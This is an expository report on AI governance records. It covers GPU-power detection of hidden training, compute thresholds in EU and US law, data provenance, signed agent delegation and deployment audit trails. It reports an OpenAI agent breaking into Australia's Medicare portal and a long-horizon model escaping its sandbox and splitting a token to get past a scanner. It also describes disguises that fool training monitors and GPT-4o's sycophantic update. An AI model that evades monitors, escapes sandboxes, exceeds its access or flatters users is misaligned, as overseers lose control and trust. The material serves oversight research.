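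Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from all other workloads. It was 98.2 percent accurate, but it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the recordings that contained no training. If only one recording in a hundred contained training, about three-quarters of the flagged recordings would be false alarms.

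They then spent five rounds trying to beat their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, including slowing the chip down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing small amounts of training into ordinary inference. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. It did worst when the evader knew how an earlier version worked. One disguise ran a copy of that version alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy started to detect the training. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other attacks of this kind, it caught between 43 and 87 percent of those it had not been trained on.

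Hiding training is likely to remain expensive because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. An evader can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it. The method is weaker when a company owns its hardware, because the company can send the inspector false readings or replay old ones, whereas a customer who rents a GPU can't alter them. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume tamper-resistant hardware that prevents this, which is covered in "Showing that nothing is missing from a record".

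An inspector can avoid the problem by measuring a chip's power use from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short, deep dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

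The hardest case to detect was diluted LoRA, in which the operator trains only a small set of added parameters and hides those updates among long stretches of inference. A classifier trained on other disguises, but not this one, detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the full model. But the detection method requires physical access to the machine, and probably a continuing presence on site.

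Both classifiers need examples of the cheating they are meant to catch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recordings of the declared work instead. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the inspector records the current during that work, and the monitor then flags any current that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

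The monitor's weak point is the reference recording of normal GPU activity. If the inspector forgets to record the idle GPU, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly when the GPU is idle, so the inspector at least knows something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The inspector sets the alarm level from a separate recording. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 in that recording completely hid one kind of disguised training. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor.

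*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on a large data centre's power supply can detect AI training, because putting a probe on every chip would be a huge job. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall. The paper's method tracks this rhythm as it drifts, and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a full day's monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train the model equally well.

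Those power readings came from a simulation, and any other load with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. None of the other three studies used a machine with more than eight GPUs. The results are good evidence that training is hard to hide on a chip that an inspector can measure. It is unknown how well the methods work in a real cluster of 20,000 chips.

Even a perfect classifier of training and inference workloads wouldn't show how many operations a workload used, or whether it involved a frontier model or a spam filter. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because reinforcement learning includes long periods of inference and developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

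### What regulators receive

The 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the example fall between the two main legal thresholds. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". It is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk, which carries additional duties. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

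California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the state's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A recital to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that applied 6ND only to its main training run could therefore undercount its compute under either law.

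The EU's documentation goes into more detail. Annex XI of the Act, as given in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, turns this into fields. Different authorities may receive different versions of the same facts:

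| Field | EU AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 | Order of magnitude only, such as 10^25 |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, by type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, or "N/A" | The same |
| Compute for inference | Operations for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens | The same |

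The developer gives the authorities one of these fields only when the AI Office asks for it, with a legal basis and a stated purpose. Companies that build on the model, such as the retailer, don't receive any of them.

Developers may enter "N/A" in the energy row when a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information, though they should describe what is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption violates the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman announced an inquiry in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Commission had replied to the complaint that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate.

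Lagodinsky has a good argument on the substance. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* explains that a developer who doesn't know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used. A developer that knows it rented 25 million chip-hours can roughly estimate the energy used, as in the calculation above, even if the host never shares its electricity readings.

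Such estimates will be hard to compare until developers include the same things in them. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported that the European Commission had opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the consultation covered how to measure the energy used to train and run AI models, and may lead to an energy label for AI.

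Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US federal government, along with their security and risk-management practices. Rahman and Tajdari note that the order was rescinded in January 2025. California's law doesn't fill the gap, because the filings that the California Department of Technology lists are reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of risks from internal use, not regular reports of compute.

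None of these rules gives regulators live data on compute. The thresholds depend on the developer's own calculations, which outsiders can't easily check. California's law requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify them.

The cloud host's records would help a regulator check the developer's declared compute. Suppose the developer in the example declared 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, but its host had billed it for 25 million chip-hours. The chips would have averaged a tenth of their peak speed. That could happen if the project was badly run or if most of the hours went to something else. A regulator with both numbers would know to ask which. However, the EU's form uses only the developer's figures.

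## Data access and the authority an agent acts under

Developers train a model on text, images or other material. Later, an agent using the model reads files, web pages and database records as it works, which normally doesn't change the model's parameters. People mostly want to know where training data came from and whether the developer had a right to use it. When an agent reads data during a run, they want to know which agent read it and on whose authority.

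### Training data: the internal record and the public summary

A developer can keep an internal provenance record that traces each document or batch to its source. A useful entry contains the web address or supplier, the collection date, the licence, a hash of the content, the filters applied, and the training runs that used the material. For scraped pages, it should also preserve any opt-out that applied on the collection date. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and a website can change its instructions to crawlers at any time.

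The public gets much less information. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. For scraped material, developers must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers that license data from rights holders must disclose that they do so and the type of content, but they don't have to name the rights holders.

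| Question | Internal provenance record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer scrape this website? | Yes or no, by web address | Only if the site was among the largest sources |
| Did this photograph go into training? | Usually, if someone searches for near-copies as well as exact hashes | No answer |
| Did the developer respect an opt-out? | Yes or no, if it saved the opt-out on the day of collection | A general description of its measures |
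| Who licensed data to the developer? | Names and contracts | Only that licences exist |

Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer used the pictures on her small website. If the developer scraped 20 million domains, the summary lists only two million of them, and a site as small as hers would probably be left out even if it was scraped. So she can learn almost nothing from its absence. If her site is listed, she still can't tell which pictures the developer kept after filtering. Other sites may also have copied her pictures, and those copies would count under the other sites' domains.

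The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can go further and request documentation on how the developer obtained, selected and filtered its data. But under a recital to the Act, the Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work for copyright. So the photographer would have to prove her own case, probably in court, and she would need the internal record to do it. The developer wrote that record too, so she would need some reason to believe that it covers everything the developer collected.

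### What an access entry must tie together

When an agent reads data during a run, an entry should connect five facts:

- the item read, down to the rows or files where possible;
- the permission in force at that moment, since an administrator may change it the next day;
- the agent instance, meaning this particular run of the agent;
- the person for whom the agent was acting;
- the purpose of the access.

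The instance matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, two agents built on the same system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their prompts. The name of the model, or even of the agent product, therefore doesn't identify the agent precisely enough. Purpose is the hardest to verify, because a database can check whether an account may read a table but not whether the reader needs the table to remove duplicates.

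A shared credential breaks the connection between the item and the other facts. In the retailer's log, the clean-up agent had its own account. Suppose instead that the retailer had given one account, "ops-agent", to three agents: the clean-up agent, one that answers customers' emails and one that forecasts demand. The database log then contains this entry:

| Time | Account | Action | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
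| 14:10:22 | ops-agent | Read from "customers" | 9,000 |

The entry may be accurate, but any of the three agents could have caused it. The retailer could compare the time with each agent's log, but the email agent may make dozens of queries a minute, and two computers' clocks can easily differ by a second or two. If one agent had opened a connection that its software didn't log, the retailer might blame the wrong agent. The retailer also couldn't block the agent responsible without blocking the other two. The section "Live monitoring and later reconstruction: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026" covers the same problem with credentials that OpenAI's agents shared.

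Giving each agent its own account is a partial fix. If the clean-up agent runs five times in parallel, the database still can't distinguish between the runs. The retailer needs an identifier for each run, and the database has to store it with each query. The trace identifier from the section on log entries can serve this purpose, but only if the retailer's software passes it to the database.

### Agent identifiers

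Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated text or images. An identifier covers more because it can also accompany an action, such as a request to a booking site. The identifier may be the only way for the company that runs the site to connect an unusual request to the rest of the agent's run.

Agents can also start other agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, although stopping a harmful agent may require stopping its sub-agents too. An identifier helps only if each sub-agent gets its own and the record links it to the parent.

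Any program can copy an identifier, and an identifier alone doesn't show that anyone gave the agent permission. Solving both problems requires a signature.

### Signed delegation, step by step

In a signed delegation, a trusted service issues a short digital document, called a delegation token, that records who has allowed which agent to do what. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens developers use to count text.) The service signs the document with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the service issued it and that nobody has changed it since.

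For the retailer's clean-up, it could work as follows.

1. The operations manager logs in to the retailer's identity service and approves the task.
2. The service issues a token to this run of the clean-up agent. The token names the manager, the run, the data, the permitted actions and the time at which the permission expires.
3. The agent sends the token with each database request. It also signs the request with a key of its own, which proves that it is the intended holder.
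4. If the agent wants a second agent to compare addresses, it asks the service for another token. The service refuses to include anything that the first token doesn't allow.
5. Before acting, the database checks the service's signature, the holder's signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the request. It then logs the token's number alongside the query.

| Contents | Token for the clean-up agent | Token for the comparison agent |
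|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| Holder | Clean-up agent, run 7731 | Comparison agent, run 7732 |
| Passed on by | Nobody | Clean-up agent, run 7731 |
| Data | Live customer table and a working copy | Names and addresses in the live table |
| Actions | Read the live table; write to the copy | Read |
| Expires | 17:00 | 14:45 |
| Purpose | Remove duplicate customers | Find matching addresses |

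With these tokens, the database would have blocked the deletion of the live table at 14:32. To finish the job, the agent would have had to request a new permission to replace the table, and the manager could have read exactly what it proposed to do.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building such a scheme on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent and a third for the delegation. They also suggest translating a person's ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that a computer can enforce. This translation is a likely point of failure. If software turned "remove the duplicate customer records" into a general right to delete, the agent could delete the shop's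 whole table even though every signature was valid.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an IETF extension to OAuth, covers the handover in step 4. It distinguishes between impersonation, where the second party becomes indistinguishable from the first, and delegation, where the second party keeps its own identity. If the retailer chose impersonation, it would recreate the shared account. The standard allows a token to list the earlier agents in the chain, but the recipient must treat them as information only and base its decision on the current holder. The standard also lets the issuing service decide how much the new token permits, so the retailer has to enforce the rule that permissions can only shrink.

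An investigator later checks the same chain from the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using a signed token in the delegation field of their log format whenever the two agents belong to different organisations. Otherwise, the second organisation could claim an authority that the first never gave. The token lets an outsider confirm what the first organisation allowed, even if the two now disagree.

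Signatures are less useful once someone controls the machine. An intruder who has both the agent's token and its key can make requests that pass every check. In the PocketOS incident, requiring a second key, as in step 3, would have prevented the agent from using the token it found, unless the key was stored where the agent could find it too.

NIST plans to demonstrate how existing products can do some of this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper proposing the project for the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples with commercial technology. The project would focus on agents inside companies and produce a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The concept paper drew more than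 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November 2026, still calls the project "planned". Until the guide exists, companies have to choose and combine the standards themselves.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

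Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time; in US time, the intrusion took place on 18 June. The account of the 1 September meeting comes from HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
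| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

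The email came 83 days after the intrusion. OpenAI documented the intrusion up to 54 days after it happened, and told no one in the Australian government for at least 29 days after that.

OpenAI had records that explained the intrusion. It could identify the task and the model, and it knew that the agent had read parts of internal files on the server, listed others, and created and read back a small test file. But a transcript is of little use for raising an alarm if nobody reads it, and nobody had recognised this run as an intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it only when it began reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Information Age reports that this review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs to review some 50 petabytes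 of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Services Australia controlled the portal and could have detected the intrusion itself but didn't. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why. Detection may have been difficult partly because the agent never logged in. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Even a good log of accounts would therefore have had no account to record. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

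The further delay after August was OpenAI's choice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes the company as saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information. Checking first can spare an agency a false alarm, but the extra weeks didn't produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, yet by the end of the month its public statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use.

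The same review found activity at three other agencies. IT-Online's account shows how hard it can be to judge an access without the other facts in the entry.

- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI couldn't say how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own policies.
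- The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. An OpenAI model used the tool, and the system returned application settings and operational logs. Credentials that a tool gives to any visitor are unlikely to identify the visitor.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents collected statistics through third-party browsing and download services. The institute's server may have recorded only those services' addresses.

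Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles had at first described the activity at these three agencies as "entirely normal". That seems fair for the institute, where attempts to bypass access controls failed and the material appears to have been public, but it is harder to accept for the exposed key.

Signed delegation wouldn't have stopped the Medicare intrusion, because the agent exploited a flaw that let it bypass all permission checks. An agent identifier on its requests might have shortened the investigation by showing Services Australia whom to call, but only if the agent's software attached it automatically and someone at the agency was looking at the requests. Inside OpenAI, a token limited to published statistics would have given a monitor a clear rule to enforce on outgoing requests.

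### What happens to the data after an agent reads it

An access log shows that an agent read something, but not how much of it reached the model. In the retailer's case, the agent compared two versions of a table with 412,000 rows, and the log might record that it read both in full. The conversation contained only 18,400 tokens by the time of the deletion. If a customer's record takes about 40 tokens, the model can have received at most about 460 records, or 0.1 percent of the table. The database did the rest of the comparison and returned the results. A data-protection regulator would need the access log and the transcripts of the agent and any sub-agents to determine how much customer data reached a model.

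The access log also doesn't record where the data went next. If the agent pasted a customer's address into a web search, the address would reach another company, and the log of outgoing tool calls would contain the evidence. Searching that log for the address might not be enough, because a model can summarise or reword what it has read. An agent may also save notes for later runs, and those notes could keep a copy of the data after the retailer has deleted the original.

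Training makes retention even harder to trace. The Medicare intrusion happened during what OpenAI's statement calls internal training and evaluation. If OpenAI used text from such a run to adjust the model's parameters, the model might retain some of what it read, even after the transcript was deleted. Services Australia can't tell from its server logs whether this happened. OpenAI would need a record of which runs contributed to which versions of the model, the same kind of provenance record the photographer needs.

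## Records of decisions to deploy a model

The software that engineers use to train and release a model rarely records who approved the release. An experiment tracker, which engineers use to compare training runs, stores each run's settings, data version and test scores. The deployment software later logs when a version went live and which account started the installation, but that account may belong to an engineer or an automated script rather than the manager who approved the release. Neither tool usually has a field for the manager's name, the evidence they relied on, or a test they agreed to skip. According to Ojewale and colleagues, this is because such tools are meant to help developers reproduce their results and were rarely designed for governance.

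### Approvals, waivers and declarations

Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of entry for people's decisions:

- An approval permits something, such as using a dataset, deploying a version or offering it to more users.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- A declaration, which the paper calls an attestation, is a person's statement that something is true, for example that the licence covers the training data.

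Each entry names the person or group responsible, gives their reasons, and cites supporting documents, such as a risk assessment. It also lists the models, datasets or deployments the decision covers and any limits, such as permitted countries or user groups. The limits matter because a manager may approve only a trial with 200 employees, and an email reading "approved" could later be mistaken for approval of a public launch.

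The framework covers a model's whole life, and pairs technical facts with decisions at each stage.

| Stage | Technical facts to record | Decisions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Data sources, licences and filters; training settings; test results | Permission to start; exceptions for particular data; which versions to release |
| Choice of a base model | Name, version, supplier and licence limits | Who owns the project; intended and excluded uses |
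| Adaptation and testing | Training data, or prompts and tools; what the tests covered | Whether the model is ready, for what purpose and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Version, prompts, settings and guardrails in service | Who approved the launch; which users may have it; who may reverse it |
| Operation | Usage, repeated tests, guardrail activity, incidents | Who handled each incident; whether to patch, suspend or roll back |

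### How the proposed system works

The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools write an entry for each notable event, such as the start of a training run or a change to a prompt. People record their decisions through a form. All entries use shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator can match an approval to the exact version it covered.

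The storage layer only adds entries and links them in a hash chain, as explained in "Showing that a record has not been altered". Companies that won't share their logs can instead publish a signed pointer that gives a record's location, its identifier and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. A bank could then link its own approval to a developer's test report without holding a copy.

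In the use layer, an auditor checks the links, filters the entries for one model and puts them in order. The auditor can also compare two releases or export part of the trail as evidence, and the system can log who viewed each export.

An industry could add its own rules to the common format. Ojewale and colleagues suggest one that requires approval before any deployment. If the deployment software enforced this rule, nobody could use it to release a model without a recorded approval. If it didn't, an auditor could still find deployments with no matching approval. In either case, the approver might not have read the test results.

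The researchers built part of this design as an open-source Python library. An engineer adds a short piece of code to a training script, and the library logs the run's settings, test results and saved versions of the model. Another component logs hashes of users' requests and the model's replies. A command-line tool prompts for the details of an approval, waiver or declaration and writes them to the same file.

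The library is good evidence that a small team can build such a trail, but not that the trail improves accountability. Because an engineer has to change little code, the researchers infer that the burden is modest. They leave to future studies the questions of how auditors use the records and whether people behave differently when they know a trail exists. The prototype doesn't encrypt its file or restrict who can read it, and its command-line tool accepts the decision-maker's name as unsigned text.

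The paper also acknowledges limits that better software wouldn't remove. A trail can show the order of events but not that one caused another. A busy service may generate millions of entries, and one product may combine several models whose records don't match. Detailed logs can also be used to watch employees and customers.

### The bank's chatbot

In the paper's mortgage scenario, the bank fine-tunes (further trains) a model on past conversations with customers. Engineers release it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for selected users. The complaint about the unsuitable mortgage comes months later.

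Ojewale and colleagues specify the kinds of entries the bank would need. The dates and details below are invented.

| Date | Entry | Details | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Approval | Base model and training conversations | Model risk committee |
| 2 April | Evaluation | Version 3 passes tests on product questions; no test of advice on affordability | Not applicable |
| 9 April | Approval | Version 3 with prompt template 7, for 5 percent of web users | Head of digital services |
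| 10 April | Deployment completed | Version 3, template 7, 5 percent of web users | Approval of 9 April |
| 20 May | Risk waiver | Template 8 may run untested until 27 May, to correct wrong interest rates | Duty manager |
| 20 May | Settings changed | Template 8 replaces template 7 | Waiver of 20 May |
| 1 June | Rollout changed | 50 percent of web and mobile users | No entry |
| 3 June | Request and reply | Time, deployment identifier, hashes of both texts | Not applicable |

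The customer used the assistant on 3 June, so the reply came from version 3 with template 8, during the 50 percent rollout. The head of digital services had approved the version, but the waiver for the template had expired a week earlier. The trail contains no approval for the wider rollout. Perhaps nobody approved it or someone approved it by email, and the bank would have to ask.

To prove that this customer was among the 50 percent, the bank needs the entry for the customer's own request, with the identifier of the deployment that answered it. The rollout setting alone isn't enough. The bank could use the hash of the reply to check a saved copy of the conversation, but only if the copy matched the original character for character.

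The evaluation entry also shows that the bank never tested the assistant's advice on affordability. Ojewale and colleagues note that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to establish why the assistant recommended this particular mortgage.

### When one name covers several versions

The bank can rely on "version 3" because it assigns its own version numbers. If it used a developer's hosted model under a general name, the developer could replace the model without the change appearing in the bank's audit trail.

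OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing the model's name (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew that update within days, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to several versions of the model in one week.

| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user of GPT-4o received |
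|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, while OpenAI released the update |
| 26–27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April | The updated version with a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text |
| 28 April, for about 24 hours | Either version, while OpenAI reversed the update |
| Afterwards | The earlier version |

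A user with a worrying reply from 24 or 28 April couldn't identify the version from the model's name and the time, because both versions were in service. OpenAI would need to store a version identifier with each reply. It would also need to store the version of the system prompt, since the prompt change on 27 April altered the model's behaviour without altering the model.

A company that builds on a hosted model can record the model name returned with each reply, using the OpenTelemetry field described in "What each log entry should contain". This helps only if the model's developer returns an exact version. Otherwise, the company could send the same test questions every day and log the answers. A sudden change in the answers would suggest a new version, though they also vary by chance.

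### How OpenAI decided to release the update

OpenAI's account also describes how it decided to release the update. Before the launch, the company had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

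None of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment specifically measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's rules made that outcome more likely. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and a strange personality wasn't formally a reason to stop one. The company has since promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to let testers' judgements block a release even when the measurements look good.

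The account is unusually candid about the testers' doubts and the decision to override them. But OpenAI wrote it a week after the launch, when it knew those doubts had been justified. The account doesn't name who approved the launch or give any test scores or the number of testers. An approval entry written before the launch could have recorded how strongly the testers objected and who overruled them.

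Approving each change to the model's training separately might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A useful audit trail would therefore have to link the approval to deploy to tests of the finished model as well as tests of each change.

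### Models used only inside the company

For major launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. A model that only employees use has no public launch, so outsiders may not know it exists. They depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub page. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission.

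In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. A monitor that checked actions one at a time could classify each step as harmless.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

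This account gives an auditor a useful description of the failures but few details of the decisions. OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the pause or the restart, name who authorised either, or state how many employees had access. It doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what result would have kept the model offline. It reports seeing no serious circumvention since the restart, but it could have missed some, as it missed the Medicare intrusion when it happened.

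In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of internal workloads remained paused until OpenAI upgraded their environments. OpenAI had assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Each assessment is the kind of deployment decision that Ojewale and colleagues would record with a named owner and conditions.

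### What developers must publish or file

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both distinguish releasing a model from using it internally. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Under this definition, a model that only the developer's employees use is not deployed.

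Before or at deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer can put this information in a system card. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's and California's requirements for these reports as identical.

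Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the California bill would have made these assessments public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the two laws. Some of its details come from the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January.

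| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
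| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Company details | No equivalent filing | A statement of the developer's owners, offices and contacts, renewed at least every two years |

Neither law requires a transparency report to name the person who approved a release. However, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer without dated records of these reviews would find it hard to prove that it had followed its framework. A developer that removes sensitive information from a published document must keep the full version for five years.

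The incident rules cover internal use, but only for very serious events. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, even without such harm, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's long-horizon model evaded a scanner but openly described what it was doing, so that case might not qualify. The Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't either.

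The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice applies to models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must carry out a full risk-management process before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Before release, they must also write a safety framework that specifies what triggers an evaluation and who is responsible for what, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Such a framework is closer to an approval record than a transparency report is. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, points out that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while the Californian reports go on the developer's website.

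The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, these are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Incidents before a model reaches the market

These European deadlines may not apply to unreleased models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act probably doesn't require a report of the intrusion.

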